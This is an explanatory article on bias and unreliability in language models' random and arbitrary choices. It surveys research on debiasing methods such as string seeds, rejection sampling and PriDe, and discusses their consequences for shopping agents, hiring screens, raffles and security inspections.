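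Careless conversion of a random number into a choice can also make some options more likely than others. Computers often supply random numbers as bytes, which run from 0 to 255. To choose among three options, a programmer might divide the byte by 3 and use the remainder. But 256 isn't a multiple of 3, so one option gets 86 of the 256 values and the other two get 85 each. The difference hardly matters with three options, but with 100, the first 56 get three values each and the remaining 44 get two, so the first 56 are each 50 per cent more likely to be chosen. The program can prevent this by discarding the surplus values (255 for three options, 200 to 255 for 100) and drawing again. Standard functions for choosing from a list, such as Python's, already avoid the problem.

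Letting the model write the code for the draw is less reliable. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a tool for running Python, and the models wrote sensible code that called Python's random-number function. The results were still badly uneven, probably because the tool started its random-number generator from the same value on every call. Telling the models to start it from the current time fixed the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could also still produce some numbers too often. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its place between calls, so that each request gets the next number in one long sequence.

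### Putting a random number in the prompt

A program can also draw the random number and leave the model to convert it into a choice. Gu and colleagues tested this on six sizes of Qwen3, including a fresh random number between 0 and 1 in each call. The earlier example, in which Qwen3-32B turned 0.639 into purple, comes from these tests. The researchers counted a p-value above 0.05 as a pass.

| Parameters (billions) | Digit from 0 to 9 | Draw from a bell curve |
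|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | below 10⁻²³¹ |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | below 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 | 0.23 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Four models had exactly the same p-value for digits, most likely because they received the same numbers, converted them all correctly and so gave identical answers. The larger models also handled unequal probabilities, such as 20, 40, 30 and 10 per cent for four directions.

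Models of 4 billion parameters or more could follow the code of a simple random-number generator without running it, and got over 90 per cent of the digits right. They struggled when the calculation involved multiplying two very large numbers. Each call also needed a different starting value from outside the model. When the models made up the starting value themselves, the bias returned.

This method has little use for an ordinary list, since the program that supplies the number can also convert it into a choice, faster and without mistakes. It is more useful when the model has to work out the options partway through a longer task. The prompt should then state the conversion rule, so that the model can't choose a rule after reading the number.

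### Random strings

Some methods use no outside number. Jang and colleagues found that asking a model to make up a number between 0 and 1 fails because the numbers cluster near the middle. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instead tell the model to write a random string of characters and use it to choose.

The model often turns a string of characters into a choice by adding up the characters' numerical codes, dividing by the number of options and taking the remainder. In the standard ASCII table, k is 107, 7 is 55, Q is 81 and z is 122, so the codes in the string k7Qz add up to 365. If there are three options, numbered 0 to 2, dividing 365 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which selects the last option.

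Adding the codes helps because the sum can be much more even than the characters. With two options, only whether the sum is odd or even matters. If each character has an odd code with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a sum of n codes is odd is

(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

If p is 0.7, one character gives a 70:30 split, but five give 50.5:49.5. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for longer lists, again assuming that the characters are independent.

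The experiment covered five models from 2024 and 2025, with ten batches of 100 calls for each task. The table shows the results for a coin that should land heads 30 per cent of the time, and for a choice among nine options, where one should come up 36 per cent of the time and the others 8 per cent each. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences multiplied by 1,000. This divergence is another measure of the distance between two distributions, and 0 means the two are identical.

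| Model | Coin, plain prompt | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Random-number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

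GPT-4o scored 117.3, exactly what a model would score by answering "tails" every time. With the string, the two models known for long reasoning, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came close to a real random number generator.

Misaki and Akiba also tested DeepSeek-R1 on lists of 2 to 64 options, and the string method beat higher temperatures, worked examples and showing the model its earlier picks. The best alternative was to use 50 rewordings of the prompt and shuffle the options. This worked well for even targets but not for uneven ones, because shuffling can't produce a 75:25 split. In rock-paper-scissors, the string method kept the model's average score near zero against ten programs built to exploit patterns. The model did worse when it was simply told to play at random.

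The method can fail if the model uses only part of its string. QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character, which brought back the bias of that character. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the calculation wrong. The model also chooses its calculation after writing the string, so it could choose one that gives the option it favours, just as it could if it read a clock before fixing a rule. The tests mostly used neutral options, such as "heads" and "rock", so they provide little evidence about this risk.

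### Comparing two strings

A single string is often less random than it looks. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six models for 1,000 strings of 16 characters each. Every model overused some characters, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. When Qwen3.5-27B used String Seed of Thought, it repeatedly began its strings with K7mP9xQ2. Summing characters that are the same on every call adds no variation.

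Their own method has the model write two strings and compare them, all in one call:

1. Write two strings of 16 characters and shuffle each one.
2. At each position, write 1 if the character in the first string has the higher code, and 0 otherwise.
3. Read the 16 digits as a binary number.
4. Divide by 2¹⁶ to get a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.
5. Convert this number into a choice or a draw from the target distribution.

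For example, if the strings had three characters, the digits 1, 0 and 1 would make the binary number 101, which is 5, and 5 divided by 2³ is 0.625.

The comparison cancels preferences that the two strings share. If two characters come independently from the same distribution, either is equally likely to have the higher code, even if the model strongly favours certain characters. Ties count as 0, so 0 is slightly more likely than 1. A model that used 29 characters equally often would produce a tie once in 29 comparisons on average, so it would write a 1 in 48.3 per cent of positions instead of 50 per cent.

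Guo and colleagues tested the method on five continuous distributions, with five batches of 200 calls each. The table shows the results for an even spread between 0 and 1. The score is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the answers and the correct one. If the draws were fair, 95 per cent of 200-draw batches would score below 0.096.

| Model | Direct request | One string | Two strings |
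|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

Using two strings did best in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution, although Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 0.096 on all five distributions. The comparison is slightly unfair to String Seed of Thought, because Misaki and Akiba designed it mainly for lists and open-ended answers.

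The results on lists depended on the task. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to write quiz questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. It put 64 per cent of the answers at C when asked directly and 38 per cent with one string. With a simplified version of the two-string method, every letter got between 24 and 26 per cent. But when the model had to choose one of seven coat colours, the same method gave blue 21 per cent of the time and brown 5 per cent, when an even choice would have given each 14 per cent.

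Most of the remaining error came from the strings rather than the arithmetic, and generating the strings with a program reduced it further. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for passwords, security tokens or anything with money directly at stake, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings.

### Letting the model accept or reject

Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique for using samples from one distribution to produce samples from another. A program proposes an option at random, and a second random step accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the program proposes again. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) use a language model for the second step. The prompt describes the target distribution, the proposal distribution and the proposed option, and the model outputs T to accept or F to reject.

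If the target gives option x a probability P(x) and the program proposes it with probability Q(x), the correct chance of acceptance is

P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x) / Q(x) for any option. Suppose the target is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and the program proposes each half the time. M is then 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4. The chance of accepting A is 0.7 / (1.4 × 0.5), which is 1, and the chance of accepting B is 0.3 / (1.4 × 0.5), which is 3/7. In 14 typical proposals, seven are A and seven are B. The model accepts all seven As and three of the Bs, which leaves A with 7 picks out of 10.

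Accepting B three times in seven is itself a random step, but the method still helps a model that can't toss a coin, because the program's coin supplies much of the randomness and the model only adjusts the result. If the model accepts four Bs in seven instead of three, its acceptance rate is wrong by 14 percentage points, but A's final share falls only from 70 to 64 per cent. The method fails if the model always takes the likelier action. It would then reject every B, because 3/7 is less than a half, and so always choose A.

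For an even choice between two options, both acceptance chances are 1, so the model should accept either option. The program's coin flip alone then determines the choice, and there is no need to ask the model.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities, from 0 to 100 per cent, on four models from 2024 and 2025. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average total variation distance from the target fell from 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06 with rejection sampling. For comparison, samples of 100 fair draws would average about 0.03. Errors also fell for the other three models, in most cases by more than half.

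The wording of the prompt explains part of the gain. When the researchers always proposed the same option, without an outside coin, Llama's error was 0.12. The model often mistakenly left M out of the formula, which gives B an acceptance chance of 0.6 in the 70:30 example. Telling the model to include M raised the full method's error slightly, to 0.07, so the benefit doesn't depend on the model calculating correctly.

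### Asking for the probabilities

Models describe distributions better than they draw from them, so a program can ask the model for the probability of each option and make the draw itself. The program first checks that the probabilities add up to 1 and rescales them if they don't. One answer from the model is enough for thousands of draws.

This is useful only when the user doesn't know the right probabilities, as when a researcher wants to simulate answers to a survey. The draws will follow the model's description exactly, including its mistakes. In the opinion survey by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's descriptions were still far from the real answers.

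### Training a model to draw fairly

Further training can make the model's own probabilities more accurate. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a stated distribution.

They compared two kinds of training. In the soft-target version, the model learns the correct probability of every possible next token. For an even draw from 1 to 10, written one digit at a time, the digit 1 should come first in 20 per cent of cases, because both 1 and 10 begin with it, and a 0 should follow in half of those. In the hard-target version, the model learns to imitate many numbers that a program has drawn from the target distribution. This is simpler but took about ten times as many training steps.

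Both versions reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 types of distribution that were not in the training data. They mostly did better than String Seed of Thought, which helped some of these models but was unreliable and used more text per pick.

The training also made answers to requests such as "name a random city" more varied. The share of different answers in 100 calls rose from 11 to 49 per cent for Qwen3-14B with soft targets, and from 6 to 40 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The share fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen model. The effect on where models placed correct answers in quizzes was mixed. Soft-target training reduced GPT-OSS-20B's distance from an even split from 0.17 to 0.06 but increased Gemma 3 27B's from 0.28 to 0.32. It also made seven of the models produce fewer usable quiz questions.

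The clearest decline was on school-level arithmetic word problems, where scores fell substantially. On a combined score for five short tests, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets and to 0.39 with hard targets, while Qwen3-14B rose from 0.68 to 0.72 with both. Each test had only 100 questions, so small changes could be due to chance. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may make models reason less on other tasks.

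When someone can write the distribution down, a random-number generator is exact and takes less computation than training a model. Training is more useful for requests where nobody can list all the valid answers in advance, but it requires access to the model's weights.

### Removing order and label effects from a judgement

A random draw doesn't suit a judged pick, because it ignores the merits of the options. Telling the model to be fair isn't enough either. In the 2023 study of multiple-choice exams, Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. Its bias towards certain letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 4.5.

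Averaging over orders works better. The program asks the question once for each rotation of the list, records the probability of each option and averages the results. In the earlier example with X and Y, the average gives X its balanced share of 75 per cent. If the model returns no probabilities, the program can count its answers instead. A near tie suggests that the model has no clear favourite on merit, and an outside draw can then settle the choice.

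With four options, every question takes four calls. To reduce the cost, Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the observed probability of a label is the product of two terms, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P_observed(label) ∝ P_prior(label) × P_content(option)

The prior is the model's preference for the label itself, including any preference for its place in the list. The content term is the model's preference for the option with that label. PriDe estimates the prior from a small sample of questions, each asked with its options in every rotation. Each option has each label once across the rotations, so averaging the logarithms of a label's probabilities cancels the effect of content.

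In the example, label A gets 0.9 when it stands for X and 0.4 when it stands for Y. Label B gets 0.1 and 0.6 in the same two cases. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the square root of the product, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.245 for B. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B.

For later questions, the program asks once and divides each observed probability by the prior. If the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, dividing gives 0.845 and 1.38, or 38 and 62 per cent after rescaling, so the corrected choice is B. For 1,000 questions with four options, rotating the options in every question takes 4,000 calls. Estimating the prior from 5 per cent of the questions takes 200 calls, and the other 950 take one each, for a total of 1,150.

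Across 20 models, PriDe reduced the lean more than averaging over orders did with the same small amount of computation, and it usually raised accuracy slightly. It mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence. A prior estimated on one subject generally worked on another, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

PriDe depends on the prior staying the same from question to question. Adding worked examples to a prompt can change a model's favourite letter, so the program would need a new estimate for each prompt format. PriDe also needs probabilities, which many current services don't return. Zheng and colleagues approximated them for GPT-3.5 by collecting 100 answers to each prompt, which removes much of the saving for a small job. They tested only models from 2023 or earlier. Neither PriDe nor averaging removes a preference based on what an option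 contains, such as a preference for famous films.

### Getting the same choice again

The most dependable way to repeat a choice is to store it. The first time a request arrives, the program saves the answer along with the question, the options and the model's name. When the request is repeated, the program returns the saved answer without calling the model. If the program sorts the options before looking up the request, a change in their order doesn't trigger a new call. Storage also preserves bad picks, so it suits arbitrary picks better than judgements that someone may need to correct.

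Saving each choice can also make choices both even and repeatable. If a website picks one of three page designs at random for each new visitor and saves the result, the designs are spread evenly across visitors, and each visitor always gets the same one.

For requests that the program hasn't seen before, using a fixed model version reduces changes over time. Some companies offer versions with a date in the name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, alongside general names that they can later switch to a newer model. Fixing the version doesn't stop the random draw between tokens, and the company may eventually withdraw that version. The software around the model can also change, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in Huang's June and August tests. Repeating a set of test questions regularly can reveal such changes.

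People who run their own server can combine greedy decoding with batch-invariant programs, which do the arithmetic in the same order however many requests arrive together. The same text then gives the same answer as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same. Rewording the question can still change the answer.

The table compares the methods:

| Method | Aim | What it needs | Remaining weakness |
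|---|---|---|---|
| Outside draw | Even or stated chances | A numbered list and a rule fixed in advance | Someone may redraw or change the rule |
| Random number in the prompt | Even or stated chances | A fresh number for each call and a model that calculates reliably | Conversion errors, especially in small models |
| String Seed of Thought | Even or stated chances without a tool | A capable model and room to reason | Repeated strings and shortcuts |
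| Dual-seed comparison | Even or stated chances without a tool | Two strings and accurate arithmetic | Related strings, extra cost and no security |
| Verbalised rejection sampling | Stated, unequal chances | An outside coin and repeated calls | The model may always accept or always reject |
| Stated probabilities, drawn by a program | Chances that the user doesn't know | A good description from the model | The description may be wrong |
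| Training for calibration | Varied answers that nobody can list in advance | Access to the weights | Weaker arithmetic in many models |
| Averaging over orders | A judgement free of place and label effects | One call per rotation | Cost, and preferences unrelated to merit |
| PriDe | The same, with fewer calls | Token probabilities and a sample of similar questions | The prior may change with the prompt |
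| Stored answer | An exact repeat | A record of earlier requests | Mistakes persist, and new wordings need new calls |
| Fixed model version | Fewer changes over time | A company that offers one | Random draws, withdrawal and changes in other software |
| Batch-invariant serving | The same answer to the same text | Control of the server and greedy decoding | Sensitivity to wording |

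## Which decisions can be left to a model's pick?

Whether a decision needs an outside draw, a quick check or neither depends largely on who an uneven pick would harm. When shopping, for example, people already leave whole purchases to *agents*, programs in which a language model reads web pages and clicks on them. If an agent's pick is biased, the buyer can lose money and a seller can lose customers.

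### Purchases

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The prompt's only instruction to the agent was to buy something that would suit a typical person. For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored". This let them estimate the effect of each feature separately.

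Their statistical model works like softmax, with each row and column adding a fixed amount to a product's score. For eight identical products, the published estimates imply these shares, where an even split would give each place 12.5 per cent:

| Model | Best place | Share there (%) | Worst place | Share there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27 | Bottom row, first column | 3 |
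| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37 | Bottom row, third column | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20 | Bottom row, second column | 6 |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by about 17 per cent.

Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove its effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain text list. The agents were responding to the prompt, because an instruction to put price first made them more sensitive to price. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's favoured row changed from the bottom to the top, so a shop's correction for the old bias would have made the new one worse.

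Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influences in money. They offered models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one listing. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o and headphones, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price rise of 19.8 per cent, while "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6 per cent.

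GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent of those where the added sentence had little effect. These averages include many trials in which a price difference decided the choice. When the two products were identical and cost the same, every model tested chose the first one nearly every time. For the models that responded to price, raising the first product's price by 3.2 per cent or less cancelled its advantage. The increase had to be 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent for two small models, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B.

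In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models, with more than 80,000 trials on 17 of them. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the basket. The products in the original pairs differed somewhat in price and rating. The researchers later matched the ratings, and then the prices as well. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the original pairs.

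The table shows how many percentage points more often a chooser picked a product when it came first, or when it had the higher rating. An effect of −50 for coming first means the chooser picked the first product about 25 per cent of the time.

| Chooser | Seen first, original pairs | Seen first, same rating and price | Higher rating, original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −5.1 | 61.8 |
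| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −39.5 | 33.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.7 | 2.9 |
| People | 4.0 | Not tested | 5.0 |

Product order had a statistically significant effect on only four of the 17 models in the original pairs, but on 13 of the 17 when both products had the same rating and price. Twelve of those 13 favoured the second product. One of the twelve was GPT-4o, which favoured the first product in the experiment by Buecheler and colleagues, so a correction that works in one shop may make the bias worse in another.

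Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more easily swayed than people. Their data support this for ratings but much less clearly for order, because the human participants never saw the matched pairs, where order affected the models most. A strong response to ratings isn't necessarily a fault. If a buyer states no preference, the better-rated product is a sensible guess, although the researchers cite evidence that customer ratings are often a poor guide to measured quality.

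### Job applicants

A candidate's place in a list can also affect whether they get a job. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 older models to choose between two closely matched CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the candidates' names swapped. The models chose the first-listed candidate in 63.5 per cent of about 30,700 usable answers, and 21 of the 22 models favoured the first-listed candidate. In a separate report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) found that most models also preferred the first-listed person when being chosen was an advantage.

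A model can be more likely to pick a résumé that comes second, even when one candidate is stronger. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India. Some met every requirement, some lacked up to three, and others added up to three preferred skills, so the researchers knew which résumé in a pair was stronger. All four open-weight models they tested picked the stronger one more often when it came second. The increase was 45 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58 per cent for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and both models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker candidate was more likely to win in that order. But the models could also declare a tie, so ties may account for some of the cases in which the stronger résumé wasn't picked.

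The quality of the candidates may help explain why the studies disagree about which position in a list has the advantage. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favoured the first of two strong options but the second of two weak ones, and that with three options they favoured the middle. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), the order of three candidates also made a marked difference. GPT-4 often gave a candidate a probability close to 0 or 1 in choices designed to be even.

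Newer commercial models did better in a test that allowed ties. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models rank sets of four applications for jobs, loans and emergency treatment. When the four differed only in the applicant's name, hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When the applications differed in quality, the models never declared a tie, and coming first in the list raised an application by an average of 0.11 places, equivalent to about one application in nine moving up a place. This figure comes from a single check, and the researchers switched reasoning off where they could, so it may not describe these models in ordinary use.

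### What a fair draw requires

If several people have an equally good claim to something, the usual fair solution is to draw lots. Washington State's administrative code requires every raffle ticket to have "an equal and fair chance" of winning (*Draw winning tickets randomly*). Nobody should be able to predict the result, because they could then arrange the entries to suit a friend. Outsiders also need a record they can check, since a rigged draw can produce the same winner as an honest one.

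The law firm Lewis Silkin describes a British advertising case in which the problem was the record of the draw. The promoter of an online giveaway said a member of her team had drawn 100 names from a hat while an independent person watched. The firm points out that nobody outside knew who the observer was or whether they were independent.

An unaided model pick fails all three requirements. The options rarely have equal chances. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the winning ticket in a raffle numbered 1 to 100 and answered as it did in the test by Jang and colleagues, ticket 47 would win every time. Assigning the tickets to entrants at random first would make the raffle fair, but only because that assignment would then decide the winner.

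The pick is also predictable, since anyone can ask the same model the same question beforehand. An organiser could even repeat the draw in private until a friend won, then publish that conversation and delete the rest. If the friend wins one draw in ten, the chance of at least one win in 20 draws is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

A screenshot of the model's answer doesn't show how likely that answer was or how many others the organiser threw away. Outsiders can't rerun the draw either, because companies don't publish the weights of their leading commercial models or the random numbers that their decoders use. With an ordinary program, anyone can repeat the draw if the organiser publishes the list of entrants and the rule in advance, then takes the random number from a source that nobody involved controls, such as the next state lottery result.

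Some lottery players have used chatbots to choose their numbers. FOX 29's *Michigan woman uses ChatGPT to pick winning lottery numbers* (2025) reports that Tammy Carvey won $100,000 in the Powerball lottery with numbers from ChatGPT, and Futurism reports a similar win of $150,000. ChatGPT's bias towards certain numbers didn't change either player's chance of winning, because the lottery drew the winning numbers. But it could reduce a jackpot winner's payout. If many people ask the same model for numbers, more of them are likely to hold the same ticket, and players with the same winning numbers have to share the jackpot.

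### One habit, many users

A model's habit of favouring one option may do no harm to a single user but can have a large effect when thousands of people rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 people each choose among four equally good cafés. If everyone always goes to their own favourite, and the favourites are evenly spread, each café gets 250 customers, even though each person's choice is completely predictable. But if all 1,000 ask a model that names the same café in 97 per cent of calls and follow its pick, that café gets about 970 customers and the other three share about 30. The users may also be worse off, because most of them will have to queue at the same café.

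The mock shop gave some idea of how this might affect sales. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the positions of eight fitness watches and counted how often each language model chose each watch. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 per cent of the time. Some brands of stapler got no sales. Shuffling removed any lasting advantage of position, so these differences came from the listings themselves.

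An early lead in sales could also grow. Other things being equal, doubling a product's number of reviews multiplied its odds of being picked over any rival by between 1.3 and 1.7, depending on the model. A product that the agents happened to favour would sell more and collect more reviews, and the agents might then favour it even more. The experiment couldn't test this because each choice stood alone.

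Sellers have a strong incentive to study how a model chooses when so many buyers use it. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful one added nearly 24 points.

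Sales are uneven even without agents, because shops put some products at the top of the page and human buyers tend to choose those. A model adds another influence that all its users share, and an update to it can shift their demand on the same day. A company that runs such a service can see this only in the totals, not in any single conversation. Shuffling the options for each user removes the imbalance caused by position, but it doesn't help a stapler that the model never chooses in any position.

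### A trivial tie

One person who would be equally happy with any option can safely let a model pick arbitrarily. If two pairs of headphones are identical and cost the same, the buyer loses nothing by taking the first one.

The buyer needs to be sure that the options are equal, because a model may pay nearly 20 per cent more for a product on the strength of one sentence about experts. To check, the buyer can read the list and ask whether they would be content with any of the options. This check is sufficient and takes less effort than testing the model for bias.

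A program that settles ties for many users needs to do more, such as letting the model answer that the options are equal and then making a random draw itself. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested answered that applications were tied whenever their content was the same, which suggests that newer models will give this answer when it is available. If the program requires a winner, the model will pick one, and its choice may well depend on where the options appear in the list.

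### An allocation among people

The person who asks a model to allocate a prize, an unpopular shift or a place in a medical trial usually isn't the one who loses by its pick. The evidence doesn't support leaving such choices to an unaided model, even if the prompt demands a random pick. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models favoured one sex in questions that gave no grounds for choosing.

Position bias can repeatedly help or hurt the same people, because many lists are alphabetical. Suppose an applicant called Adams competes for ten jobs, each time against one equally good rival lower down the list. At the average rate Rozado measured, Adams could expect to win 6.35 of the ten, while an applicant called Young, always listed second, could expect to win 3.65. If employers used different models, this would cancel out some of the bias only if the models favoured different positions, and 21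 of Rozado's 22 models favoured the same one.

When people have equal claims, a draw made outside the model, with a published record, is enough. The model can still help before the draw, for example by finding duplicate entries.

When a decision should depend on merit, the model can score each application separately, so the other applicants and their order can't affect the score. Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 also showed differences that a yes-or-no question missed. For one software job, removing three required qualifications from a résumé lowered the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it from 72.0 to 59.5, but when asked yes or no, the model still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time.

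An employer who uses a model's scores to screen applications has to set a threshold, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. The score that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for GPT-OSS-120B. The employer therefore has to test the model on applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and a person should review the close cases.

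### A choice an opponent can anticipate

Some picks have to be unpredictable to someone trying to guess them, such as which server to inspect, which expense claims to audit or which bag to search. That person may be able to send the same model a similar prompt thousands of times and detect any lean in its picks.

The best strategy often involves unequal chances. Suppose a guard can inspect one of two servers, and a successful attack would cost $3 million on the first and $1 million on the second. Let p be the chance that the guard inspects the first. An attack on the first then costs 3(1 − p) million on average, and an attack on the second costs p million. The guard does best to make these equal, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other:

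3(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.75

The average loss is then $0.75 million, whichever server the attacker chooses. GPT-4o turned a requested 70:30 split into 100:0, and a guard that did the same here would always inspect the first server. The attacker would then always attack the second, raising the average loss to $1 million.

Models can help work out how likely each option should be, because that calculation has a correct answer. The Gemini models in the server experiment identified the best strategy and failed only when they had to carry it out. A program should therefore make the draw, using a random-number generator designed for security, because an opponent can predict some ordinary generators after seeing enough of their output.

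Counting past picks isn't a sufficient check, because a guard that inspected the servers in strict rotation would pass it.

### A judged choice with a clear best option

Leaving the choice to a model is easiest to justify when one option is clearly better, because the options' merits usually affect the pick more than their positions in the list. The shopping agents almost never went wrong when the buyer named a budget, a colour or a brand. But when products differed only by 0.1 stars in rating, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the higher-rated one 28.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 failed about 15 per cent of the time. Errors were far less frequent when the difference in rating or price was larger. Mistakes over small differences matter less to the buyer.

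A decision can be left to a model only if the model can clearly distinguish the better option, even when the difference is obvious to an expert. In the résumé experiment, one candidate was stronger by design, yet the order of the candidates still affected the result. A simple check is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and accept the answer only if the model picks the same option both times.

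As an invented example, suppose a model never declares a tie and picks the stronger of two candidates 45 per cent of the time when that candidate comes first and 90 per cent of the time when it comes second. If the model is asked once in each order, the stronger candidate wins both times in 40.5 per cent of cases (0.45 × 0.90) and the weaker one in 5.5 per cent (0.55 × 0.10). The two answers disagree in the other 54 per cent of cases, which should go to a person. When the answers agree, they are right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for a single answer with the candidates in random order.

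Reversing the order of the options can't reveal a bias towards something in the options themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports simulations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B judged pools of résumés, half written by people and half by the judging model. Candidates who had used the judging model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted. For important decisions, someone should therefore compare a sample of the model's picks with those of people who know the subject.

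Human judges have biases too. Roy and colleagues cite field experiments that found hiring discrimination in the United States and India. Cherep and colleagues cite studies in which the order of the options affected people's choices, sometimes strongly. An employer deciding whether to use a model should therefore test it against its own recruiters on the same applications, varying the order for both.
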